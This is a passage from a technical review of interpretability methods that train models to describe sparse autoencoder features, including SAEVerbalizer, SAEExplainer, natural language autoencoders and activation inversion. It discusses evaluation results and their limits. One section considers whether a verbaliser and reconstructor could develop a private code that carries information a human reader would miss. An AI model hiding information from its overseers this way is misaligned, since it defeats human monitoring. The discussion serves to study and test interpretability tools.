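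L = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the tokens of the label, not the prompt, which never varies. For a feature labelled "river names", training raises the probability of "river" after the prompt and of "names" after "river". The largest models train in about two hours. After training, the verbaliser writes up to 15 tokens for each new feature, choosing the most probable token at every step.

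Meng and colleagues' default version uses Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 and 48,000 labels. Its weights are public as THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, but using them also requires the SAE that supplies the directions.

### Agreement with labels it has not seen

Meng and colleagues tested the verbaliser on three sets of features that it had not trained on:

- **Train-standard:** 1,000 features from the whole dictionary that meet the training standard.
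- **Low-index gold:** 200 features from near the start of the dictionary that meet the gold standard.
- **Global gold:** 1,000 features from the whole dictionary that meet the gold standard.

A feature's position in the dictionary matters because of how Google trained these SAEs, which belong to the Gemma Scope 2 collection. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that training covers several nested widths of the dictionary. The smaller widths tend to hold coarse features that the SAE uses often, and the larger ones have room for more specific concepts.

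The table gives reference agreement, the percentage of features for which a lenient judge says the new explanation matches Neuronpedia's.

| Training labels | Train-standard | Low-index gold | Global gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (backbone) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 74.0 | 41.3 |
| 6,000 | 41.8 | 76.0 | 44.2 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 80.5 | 49.2 |
| 24,000 | 51.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 56.1 |

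The first 1,500 labels produce about 70% of the improvement on the two global sets and over 90% on the low-index set. Using 32 times as many labels adds around 15 points on the global sets and 6.5 on the low-index set. The early gain suggests that the backbone could already use much of the information in the direction, and that training mainly taught it what kind of answer to give.

The backbone's scores of 1.2% to 2.5% are therefore weak evidence of what an untrained model can do. It had one attempt per feature, at one strength, with no explanation in the prompt of what an intervention is. The much smaller untrained model that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested reached about 51% with 32 attempts per feature and a different prompt. The two figures come from different features and judges, but the gap is far too large to attribute to training alone.

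A stricter label standard made little difference to the scores. The default verbaliser agreed with 52.3% of the train-standard labels and 56.1% of the global gold ones, and with 12,000 training labels the two figures were almost the same. Position in the dictionary mattered much more. The low-index gold features scored 24 points higher than the global gold ones, although both met the same label standard. Coarse features may be easier to describe, and may also be easier to match under the judge's lenient rules.

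All three sets contain only features that passed the filter, so the scores do not apply to a feature picked at random from the dictionary. Most features have no trustworthy reference label to compare against.

### The effects of model size and layer

Meng and colleagues trained verbalisers from Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, at four layers in each. The table gives reference agreement on the train-standard set after training on 12,000 labels, with the layer number in brackets.

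| Backbone | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19.6 (7) | 18.7 (13) | 8.9 (17) | 3.9 (22) |
| 4B | 32.9 (9) | 29.4 (17) | 21.9 (22) | 11.2 (29) |
| 27B | 48.1 (16) | 39.4 (31) | 40.3 (40) | 24.5 (53) |

Larger models do better, and within each model agreement is generally higher at earlier layers. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more capacity and an early injection leaves more layers to process the direction. An early injection also leaves more layers to train, since everything up to the injection point is frozen.

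However, each cell uses a different SAE, so the features and their labels change with the model and the layer. Arad and colleagues found that late layers tend to contain features that drive the output. Labels based on activating text describe these features less well, so a verbaliser could describe one correctly and still disagree with its reference label.

Agreement stayed low for the weakest combinations even with more labels. At the latest layer of the 1B model, increasing the number of labels from 12,000 to 48,000 raised agreement only from 3.9% to 5.5%.

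Meng and colleagues also tried five wordings of the prompt, four injection positions, and a version that partly replaces the existing activity instead of only adding to it. These variations changed the default verbaliser's scores by about three points at most. Injection strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 worked about equally well, but at 0.01 agreement on the train-standard set fell from 52.3% to 18.9%. A strength of 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.5 to activity of length 50.

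For each of these comparisons, the researchers trained a new verbaliser with the changed setting. The results show that a model can learn to work with almost any reasonable strength, but they do not show that a verbaliser trained at one strength would work at another.

### Features from another dictionary

A verbaliser learns to describe directions in the residual stream at one layer, and any SAE trained on that layer has decoder directions in the same space. Meng and colleagues took the default verbaliser and, without further training, gave it features from a second layer-16 dictionary, which has about 65,000 entries instead of 262,000.

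On the smaller dictionary, agreement was 64.4% on the train-standard set, 56.5% on low-index gold and 65.9% on global gold. The two global scores are higher than for the larger dictionary used in training. This may be because a smaller dictionary has less room for specific features, so its features are broader on average and easier to match. If so, its low-index features should be the easiest to match, but they scored lowest. Whatever made low-index features easy in the larger dictionary does not seem to apply in the smaller one.

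Some of the new features may also be close copies of old ones. Both SAEs break down the same activity, so they probably share many directions, and the researchers kept training and test features apart only within the larger dictionary. The experiment usefully shows that one verbaliser can work for several dictionaries at a layer, but it is weaker evidence that the verbaliser can describe unfamiliar directions.

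### Features from another model

Directions from a different model need translating first, because the two residual streams have different dimensions and store concepts in different directions. Meng and colleagues used an adapter, a single layer that computes

A(x) = Wx + b

To train it, they ran the same text through a small Gemma model and the 27B backbone. At every token, they paired the small model's activity x with the large model's activity y, then adjusted W and b to bring A(x) as close as possible to y. The training needs only ordinary text, with no feature labels. Pairing the activity is easy because all the Gemma 3 models they used split text into the same tokens.

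The adapter learns to translate whole activity vectors, but a decoder direction is a change in activity. The right translation of a direction v is therefore the change that it makes to the adapter's output:

A(h + v) − A(h) = (Wh + Wv + b) − (Wh + b) = Wv

The bias b appears in both terms and cancels. For example, suppose W doubles the first number in a vector and leaves the second alone, and b is (5, 5). Activity of (1, 1) becomes (7, 6). Adding the direction (1, 0) gives activity of (2, 1), which becomes (9, 6). The change is (2, 0), which is W times the direction. Including the bias would have added the same irrelevant vector to every feature.

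In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) also moved feature vectors between models using only the matrix. Their results suggest how much information such a map can lose. When they translated activity from Gemma-2-2B into the space of Gemma-2-9B and had the larger model finish the computation, its prediction loss was 39% higher than normal. Translated vectors for changing the language of a response worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

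Meng and colleagues compared the adapter and the 27B verbaliser with verbalisers trained directly on each small model's own features. The table gives reference agreement.

| Features from | Verbaliser | Train-standard | Low-index gold | Global gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 7 | Own, 24,000 labels | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |
| 1B, layer 7 | 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| 4B, layer 9 | Own, 24,000 labels | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
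| 4B, layer 9 | 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |

For the 1B model, the adapter was slightly better on all three sets. On the train-standard set, however, the 1B model's own verbaliser scored 19.6% when trained on only 12,000 labels, slightly better than the adapter. The researchers also used the low-index features to decide when to stop training the adapter, so the gain on that set may be slightly inflated. For the 4B model, the adapter scored about 5 to 7 points lower. The adapter's main advantage is that it needs no labels for the small model's features.

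The 27B verbaliser agreed with 52.3% of the train-standard labels for its own features, but with only 18.2% of those for the 1B model's features. If small verbalisers scored low only because they lacked capacity, the large one should have done much better on the 1B model's features. Either the adapter loses a lot of information, or the 1B model's features and labels are harder to match.

### Combining and reversing directions

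Reference agreement is measured for each feature separately. Meng and colleagues also injected vectors that don't correspond to any single feature, to see how the verbaliser's answers depend on the vector.

Joint injection adds two directions at once, each at half the usual strength. Given a feature for love and enthusiasm and another for coffee, the verbaliser wrote "love of coffee". Features for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and features for coffee and morning gave "morning coffee". The verbaliser had trained only on single directions, so it can't have learned these combinations as labels. The examples show that it can pick up two directions at once, though combining "morning" and "coffee" into a phrase is easy for a fluent language model.

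In sign reversal, the researchers subtract the direction instead of adding it. Features in a standard SAE never fire at negative values, and reversing a direction need not give the opposite concept. The verbaliser's answers for reversed directions stayed close to the original subject. Reversing features described as "lessons learned" and "lessons" gave "lesson plan" for both, and reversing two features about recent events gave "dates and years" for both.

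In each pair, the two decoder directions are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.09 and 0.18. Meng and colleagues take the matching shifts as evidence that the verbaliser has learned how meaning changes with a direction's sign, rather than attaching a fixed label to each direction. But nobody knows what a reversed direction should mean, so we can't tell whether "lesson plan" is correct. The answers could equally come from a verbaliser that responds mainly to a direction's subject and only weakly to its sign.

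The researchers selected all these examples and did not report how often joint injection or reversal produces nonsense.

### Where it differs from Neuronpedia

The same applies to their comparison of individual labels. Neuronpedia labels the "forever" feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser wrote "forever". For a feature that peaks on "nasty", Neuronpedia has "describing bad or unpleasant things" and the verbaliser wrote "nasty". For one that peaks on "sometimes", Neuronpedia has "introduces contingencies" and the verbaliser wrote "sometimes".

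Another feature fires at the start of words such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Neuronpedia's label is "Gu followed by letters or syllables", and the verbaliser's is "gu- prefix", which means essentially the same thing. By contrast, the untrained model of Kharlapenko and colleagues could not explain a similar feature for words beginning with "Char".

The verbaliser's labels are not always better. Its label for the feature that peaks on "lively" was "lively atmosphere", although the word also appears in passages about debates and music. Its label for a feature that peaks on "utmost" before words such as "respect", "care" and "precision" was "utmost importance", which is narrower than Neuronpedia's "utmost care, respect, or seriousness".

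Reference agreement doesn't capture most of these differences. The judge would probably accept "forever" as a match for "lasting, enduring, eternal states", so the verbaliser would score no higher for giving the exact word than for copying the vague label. The researchers went back to the activating examples to decide which label was better.

### Errors in the training labels

Meng and colleagues list several limits. They ran each setting once, so they don't know how much the scores vary with the random seed. With only 200 features, sampling error alone makes the low-index scores uncertain by about five points in either direction. The verbalisers and SAEs all come from the Gemma family, and the verbaliser may have learned mistakes from its training labels.

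A trained model can sometimes write more accurate labels than the ones it learned from. Pepper and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B, keeping the model frozen and training only a small transformation of the injected vector. They had a model write text from each label and counted how often the text made the feature fire at all. The rate was 69.7% for the trained system's labels and 50.0% for the training labels. Part of the gap arises because the system could choose the best of six attempts. When the training labels were given the same advantage, by choosing the best from each label and five paraphrases, their rate rose to 60.4%.

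One example is the event-handling feature that an untrained model had described as a small hill. Its original label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. Text written from that label made the feature fire 2% of the time. The trained system generated the label "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and text written from it made the feature fire every time.

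Freezing the model lowered the rate only slightly. Fine-tuning a small addition to the model's weights on the same kind of data gave a rate of 62.3% for Llama-3.1-8B features, compared with 59.2% for the frozen version. A transformation with far more parameters nearly memorised the training labels but did no better on new features.

Pepper and colleagues compare the improvement to fitting a line through noisy measurements, where the line can be closer to the truth than any single point. This works for errors that differ from label to label, because they tend to cancel out, but not for errors that most of the labels share. If explainers usually name a broad topic when the feature responds to a particular word, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

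The filter used for SAEVerbalizer should remove many of the first kind of error, such as labels that don't fit their examples. It is less able to remove the second kind, because the judge sees only the strongest examples, as the explainer often does. Meng and colleagues note that the training labels could come from other sources, including agentic methods, of which SAGE is an example.

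## Training an explainer on the subject model's own responses

The subject model's own responses can help correct errors that a verbaliser would otherwise inherit from its training labels. SAEExplainer (He et al., June 2026) uses these responses as a training signal. The explainer first learns to imitate labels, and further training then favours explanations that make the feature fire.

Two other methods from 2026 need no feature labels. A natural language autoencoder learns to describe a model's activations well enough for a second model to reconstruct them from the description. An activation inverter learns to write text that reproduces a given direction inside the subject model.

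### Rewarding labels that make the feature fire

The explainer in SAEExplainer is the chat version of the subject model. Its prompt contains a placeholder, and after the second layer He and colleagues add the feature's decoder direction at that position, scaled to the length of the activity already there. They first fine-tune the explainer on Neuronpedia's default labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features, depending on the dictionary and layer. The next stage uses new features and no labels:

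1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations for a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the subject model and the SAE. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any token in its four texts.
4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the better explanation in a training pair. The worse one is the best of the candidates that score at least 15% lower.

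Suppose the six candidates score 80, 74, 60, 20, 0 and 0. The pair consists of the candidates that scored 80 and 60, since 74 is too close to 80. The researchers describe the worse explanations as plausible but failing to activate the feature, yet here the worse one activates it strongly. Some pairs therefore teach the explainer to write explanations that activate the feature more strongly, rather than to tell a right explanation from a wrong one.

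The explainer learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

averaged over all pairs. Here y₁ is the better explanation and y₂ the worse one, π is the probability that the explainer gives to an explanation, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made at the start of the round. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the first round.

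At the start, the explainer and the copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the explainer doubles the probability of the better explanation and halves that of the worse one, the number inside σ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss takes into account which explanation scored higher but not by how much, so a lead of 15% counts as much as a tenfold lead.

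After the first round, the improved explainer writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and the researchers repeat the process. For one Llama-3.1-8B feature, the explainer's label before DPO was about naval ships and their specifications, and it scored 0 on generative accuracy. After one round, the label mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ships, and scored 0.8. After the second, it specified the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and scored 1.

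Another example is a Gemma-2-9B feature related to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's label for it, "web development", failed to activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label names Dart, its core library, a particular file, a class called "Zone" and the terms "async" and "Future". The sentence that activated the feature far beyond its recorded maximum contains all of these.

SAEExplainer's label is clearly the better guide to this feature. But the reward depends on the highest activation anywhere in the text, so a label that lists many specific terms can get a high reward even if only one of them makes the feature fire, and the high activation doesn't show which one.

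### Comparison with labels from larger models

He et al. tested SAEExplainer on 300 new features from each of six layers, two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia's default labels, labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote from activating examples, and descriptions from an Activation Oracle. The table shows averages across the six layers.

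| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy (%) | Input score (%) | Output score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 23.4 | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| Neuronpedia default | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

SAEExplainer learned from the default labels and scored much higher than they did on all three measures. Its lead over labels from the larger models was smaller, and it sometimes scored below them. In layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, its input score was 84.3%, compared with 86.3% for both Claude and GPT-5. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, its output score was 38.3%, compared with 39.3% for Claude and 40.0% for GPT-5. Guessing would score about 33% on that test, so none of the labels for that layer helped much in predicting how the features affect the output.

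In two layers, another method's labels also led to lower activation on the sentences that shouldn't activate the feature, though the differences were tiny.

For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimated the lead over GPT-5's labels at 5.9 points on generative accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 9.7. That estimate is based on a score of 52.5% for GPT-5's labels, but they scored 54.5% in the main comparison, so the lead may be nearer 4 points. On the output score, the lead was 6 points, with an interval that extended down to zero.

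### A reward that resembles the test

The reward and generative accuracy measure almost the same thing, because both depend on the feature's peak activation in short texts written from the explanation. He et al. worded the two prompts differently so that the explainer couldn't adapt to one of them, but an explanation that does well with one will probably do well with the other. The input test also uses text written from the explanation. SAEExplainer's lead on these two measures therefore shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that its explanations are better in general.

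The output score is stronger evidence because the reward never involves amplifying the feature. On that score, SAEExplainer beat GPT-5's labels by an average of 4.6 points. Some of this lead may come from its wording. The judge is instructed to look for the explanation's literal words as well as its themes, so a label with many specific terms gives the judge more to find.

The researchers also found that optimising harder for the reward can make explanations worse in other ways. When they increased the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 and then 10, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They suggest that a larger pool makes it easier to find an explanation with a very high activation, and that such explanations tend to cover less of the feature's meaning.

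A small human study is less closely tied to the reward. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features and, for each feature, tried to tell a passage that strongly activates it from one with a similar meaning that doesn't activate it. They were right for 43.7 features on average with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would get 25 right on average. This supports the claim that SAEExplainer's labels are more precise, but a label that covers only a feature's strongest activations could still do well on this test.

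This reward is likely to produce labels that leave out part of what a feature responds to. Detection on ordinary text would penalise those labels, but the comparison doesn't include it.

SAEExplainer still depends on the labels it starts from. With a fixed budget of 15,000 features, it did better when 10,000 were used for imitation and the two DPO rounds shared the other 5,000 than when each of the three stages had its own 5,000. This is probably because DPO only compares explanations that the explainer already writes, so if none of the six candidates mentions the right word, the explainer can't learn to use it.

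### Do different features get different labels?

He and colleagues also tested for collisions, in which unrelated features get similar labels. They took 2,000 new features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the cosine similarity of each pair's decoder directions, then used an embedding model to measure the similarity of each pair's labels. They counted how many of the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions were also among the 10% with the most similar labels.

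The share was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.66% for Claude's and 3.74% for SAEExplainer's. It would be about 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. By this measure, the default labels are worse than unrelated ones, because features with very different directions are especially likely to have similar labels.

Shared stock phrases are one probable cause. For example, two features with dissimilar directions both have default labels that begin "Technical terms related to", followed by web development and design for one and databases and software development for the other. SAEExplainer labels the first as styling HTML page elements and the second as code that fills a database with initial data.

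The result is evidence that SAEExplainer's labels are more specific, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because random specific labels would collide less too. It also covers only the pairs that are furthest apart, not the near neighbours that McCann's discrimination score tests.

### Describing activity well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbaliser receives the subject model's activity at one token position and describes it in text. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activity from that text alone. The design resembles an SAE's, with a written description in place of the list of feature activations.

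Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activity, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. At each step, the verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activity vectors. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to good reconstructions more probable, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

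FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the subject model, but an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers give both copies a warm start before reinforcement learning. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each passage a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's answer from the subject model's activity at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activity from the answer. The warm start gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

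The method needs no labels for individual features, but training starts from Claude's guesses about what another model is representing. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases, and the style of Claude's answers persists through the rest of training.

### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

The objective does not require the description to be readable or true. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, with wording that carries information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

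A description in plain English can still be false, because it only has to help the reconstructor find the right vector. A false statement can do that if it is about the right topic. In one example, the subject model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. The chronicle's name still gives the reconstructor a lot of information about the topic.

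The researchers tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most on average, but deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The objective therefore gives some reward for false but relevant claims. The results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

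Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows a description contains enough information to identify the activity, but not that the description is correct. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the system could convert activity to text and back, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers classified the same activity better than the system did.

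This is difficult partly because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbaliser and can adapt to its habits. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the score with that reconstructor and the score with an independent one, and judges the truth of each claim separately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's researchers say they read the descriptions for themes rather than single claims and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

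### Giving the verbaliser a single feature

These verbalisers train on whole activation vectors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave one an SAE feature's vector instead, with no further training. They report "passable explanations for some SAE features", which sometimes matched the examples that most strongly activate the feature or its existing label. They call the experiment very unscientific and say they don't know why it sometimes works.

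They also tried to score existing labels by using the reconstructor to turn each label into a vector and comparing it with the feature's own vector. The similarity was almost always very low, which is unsurprising because the reconstructor learned to produce whole activity vectors, and a feature is only one part of one.

An independent researcher later tested whether the verbaliser for one model can describe features from another. The researcher used a linear map to translate the decoder directions of 45 Qwen2.5-7B features into the space of Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma verbaliser described the translated directions, and the Qwen verbaliser described the originals. An embedding model then measured how similar the two descriptions of each feature were.

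On average, the similarity was 0.16 higher for two descriptions of the same feature than for descriptions of different features. The gap rose to 0.21 when the researcher mixed each translated direction with Gemma's average activity, which makes the result more like the input the verbaliser was trained on. Both gaps were far larger than expected by chance.

A translated direction can produce a misleading description. For a feature that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes", the Gemma description is about preparing mushrooms. It is fluent and specific, so someone without the original label would have no reason to doubt it. The experiment measures agreement between two verbalisers with similar training, so both could also be wrong in the same way.

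### Writing text instead of a description

An explanation is hard to verify because someone has to decide what it predicts. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, avoid this problem by training a model to write examples instead of explanations. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction and writes text that should produce that direction in the subject model. Anyone can check this by running the text through the subject model.

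The reward for a text x, given a direction v, is

s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over the tokens t

where hₜ(x) is the subject model's activity at token t. During training, only the last 16 tokens count.

For SAE features, the researchers mainly use the encoder direction, because the feature's activation depends directly on this cosine:

activation = ReLU(‖v‖ ‖hₜ‖ cos(v, hₜ) + b)

Suppose v has length 1, the activity has length 80 and the bias b is −10. A cosine of 0.1 gives 8 − 10 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, while a cosine of 0.2 gives 16 − 10 = 6.

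The MAEM starts as a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B. It first trains on 8 million pairs, each consisting of a direction and a text. In half of the pairs, the direction is the activity at some token and the text is what produced it. In the other half, the direction comes from the SAE and the text is a passage that strongly activates that feature. The model then trains with reinforcement learning on the reward. Neither stage needs written labels. The finished model also accepts kinds of directions it never trained on, such as steering vectors.

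The training does well at its own objective. For activity from new documents, a single MAEM text reached an average cosine of 0.76 with the target, after subtracting the model's average activity from both, compared with 0.57 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The texts also read naturally, and an independent language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages the activity came from.

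### How often the text activates a feature

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the MAEM on 512 features from a dictionary of about 131,000 that it had not trained on. A single text activated the feature 83% of the time. At least one text activated the feature 89% of the time with eight texts per feature, and 94% of the time with 64. The best of eight activated the feature more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus 31% of the time.

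Rare features account for most of the failures. With eight texts, the success rate was 62% for the rarest quarter of features and 97% to 98% for each of the other three quarters.

The method did much worse on a dictionary of about 2 million features, even though its training directions came from that dictionary. On 512 features kept out of training, eight texts succeeded about 46% of the time from encoder directions and 50% from decoder directions. The researchers suggest that features in a larger dictionary are narrower and so harder to hit, but they haven't tested this.

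The two directions gave similar results in this test, and the decoder direction was at least as good a guide to activating text as the encoder direction. This matters for verbalisers such as SAEVerbalizer, which receive only the decoder direction.

### From generated examples to a label

A text that activates a feature doesn't show what else would activate it. To get a description, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave an explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, MAEM texts instead of corpus passages. The explainer saw 16 examples for each feature, with the activating tokens marked. The same model then judged 20 passages that activate the feature and 20 that don't, 10 of which nearly do.

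They tested natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions both as examples for the explainer and directly as labels. The table gives balanced accuracy for detection and fuzzing, where guessing scores 0.5, followed by the percentage of passages the judge got right in detection.

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
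| 16 corpus passages | 0.810 | 0.775 | 71 | 91 |
| 16 strongest MAEM texts | 0.680 | 0.644 | 38 | 99 |
| 16 MAEM texts with varied wording | 0.694 | 0.655 | 40 | 98 |
| 4 NLA descriptions as examples | 0.668 | 0.639 | 37 | 96 |
| NLA description as the label | 0.533 | 0.534 | 7 | 100 |
| Label of a different feature | 0.504 | 0.503 | 7 | 94 |

Labels based on MAEM texts were too narrow. Using them, the judge rejected nearly all the passages that don't activate the feature, but accepted only 38% of those that do, compared with 71% when using labels based on corpus passages. The gap appeared at every level of activation strength.

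One feature fires on words for scientific findings, such as "identified", "revealed" and "discovered". In each of its four strongest MAEM texts, an analysis finds dozens or large numbers of known compounds, genes or other items. From these texts, the explainer described the feature as a recurring template about computational analyses, and this label had a detection score of 0.62. The label based on corpus passages, which came from several kinds of study, scored 0.88.

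The MAEM texts lack variety because the reward is for matching the direction as closely as possible, not for matching it in different ways. By one measure of diversity, eight MAEM texts are equivalent to about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for the eight strongest corpus passages. Choosing the most varied of 64 MAEM texts hardly increased their diversity. The texts for a feature may all illustrate the same part of what it responds to, even when their wording differs.

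The corpus labels had some advantages. The explainer's corpus examples were ordinary web text, like the test passages, and contained almost twice as many tokens as the MAEM texts. The explainer refused to describe 56 of the 512 features when shown MAEM texts, compared with six when shown corpus passages. Counting refusals as guesses widens the gap slightly, to 0.807 for the corpus labels against 0.660 for the MAEM labels.

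MAEM texts can also lead to the better label. For a feature that fires on "perpetuate" and its variants, the label based on MAEM texts also mentioned "propagate" and scored 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the corpus label. The researchers selected this feature as a best case.

The NLA results suggest caution about the "passable explanations". Used directly as labels, the NLA's descriptions scored barely above a label taken from a different feature. However, this NLA was for a different model from the ones Lin and Chanin used, and it received encoder directions. As in its training, its descriptions are also about how a particular text is likely to continue, and a judge may not know how to apply them to other passages. The descriptions did contain relevant words, since an explainer shown where the feature fired on them wrote labels about as good as those based on MAEM texts.

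### Features that a direction may not reveal

The MAEM fails far more often on some kinds of feature than on others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues sorted features by what their corpus passages have in common, and compared the MAEM with a language model that was given 16 of those passages but not the feature's direction. The table shows the percentage of features that none of eight texts activated.

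| What the feature responds to | MAEM, from the direction | Language model, from passages |
|---|---|---|
| A position in a template | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| A position in a list or table | 29.2 | 3.4 |
| A repetition of earlier text | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| A named entity | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| A word | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| A topic | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A shortage of activating text does not explain the MAEM's failures. In a larger sample, the features it failed to activate fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 61 million tokens. The language model's results show that newly written text can activate most of them. On these features, the MAEM tends to write coherent text about something related.

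The researchers conjecture that some directions do not fully specify the context in which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on a comma only if the phrase before the comma has appeared earlier in the text. The direction might reveal the comma but not the repetition, and a model given only the direction would write ordinary sentences with commas.

An encoder direction, together with the bias and the subject model's weights, determines exactly when a feature fires, so the conjecture that a direction doesn't fully determine the context can't be literally true of encoder directions. It makes more sense as a claim about what a model can work out from a direction without testing its guesses. A decoder direction could literally not fully determine the context, because two features can share a decoder direction and have different encoder directions.

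Alternatively, the MAEM may have had too little practice with such features. To test this, the researchers trained it further on the features it had failed to activate, using passages that do activate them. In a sample of 1,998 features, this fixed 26 and broke 304 that had worked. In a related experiment, mixing in features that the MAEM already handled reduced the damage but fixed no more of the failures. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, though a different training method might still succeed.

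If the conjecture is right, natural language autoencoders and Activation Oracles should also do badly on these features, but the researchers have not yet tested this. SAEVerbalizer's reference agreement can't show whether the conjecture is right, because its filter against vague labels probably removes many features that depend on position.

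## Whether a verbaliser reads the direction or relies on what it already knows

A verbaliser can produce the right label without working out what the injected direction represents. Suppose a feature fires on the names of rivers and the verbaliser outputs "river names". It could have arrived at that label in four ways, each of which needs a different control.

| How the verbaliser gets the label | Example | Control |
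|---|---|---|
| Decoding the direction | Its layers process the vector and arrive at the idea of river names | Directions and labels unlike those in training |
| Copying a neighbour | The vector resembles that of a training feature labelled "names of rivers and lakes" | A lookup that returns the label of the most similar training feature |
| Guessing a common label | Many training features have labels about place names | A zero vector, a random vector or another feature's vector |
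| Using world knowledge | The vector conveys only "Thames", which the verbaliser knows is a river | A verbaliser that knows different facts from the subject model |

If the lookup scores as well as the verbaliser, copying is enough to explain the score. If the score stays as high when researchers swap the vectors between features, the verbaliser is guessing. World knowledge is harder to rule out, because every description depends on knowing what words mean. It becomes a problem when the verbaliser adds something that the subject model doesn't represent. No control detects decoding directly, so researchers infer it when copying, guessing and world knowledge can't account for the score.

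Guessing is the easiest to test for. In the work on vision features, random directions produced much worse explanations than real ones, so the explanations were not just common phrases. But a habit of giving common answers can hide what a model has decoded. Bauer and colleagues found that Activation Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what is asked. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling the user what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" was higher for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one about 83% of the time.

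### A model trained on its own features

Belinda Li and colleagues tested for copying in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE of about 131,000 features for each layer. They trained explainers to answer questions such as "What does X mean at layer 12?", with a feature's direction in place of X, by producing the feature's Neuronpedia label. They tested each explainer on 1,550 new features, 50 from each of 31 layers.

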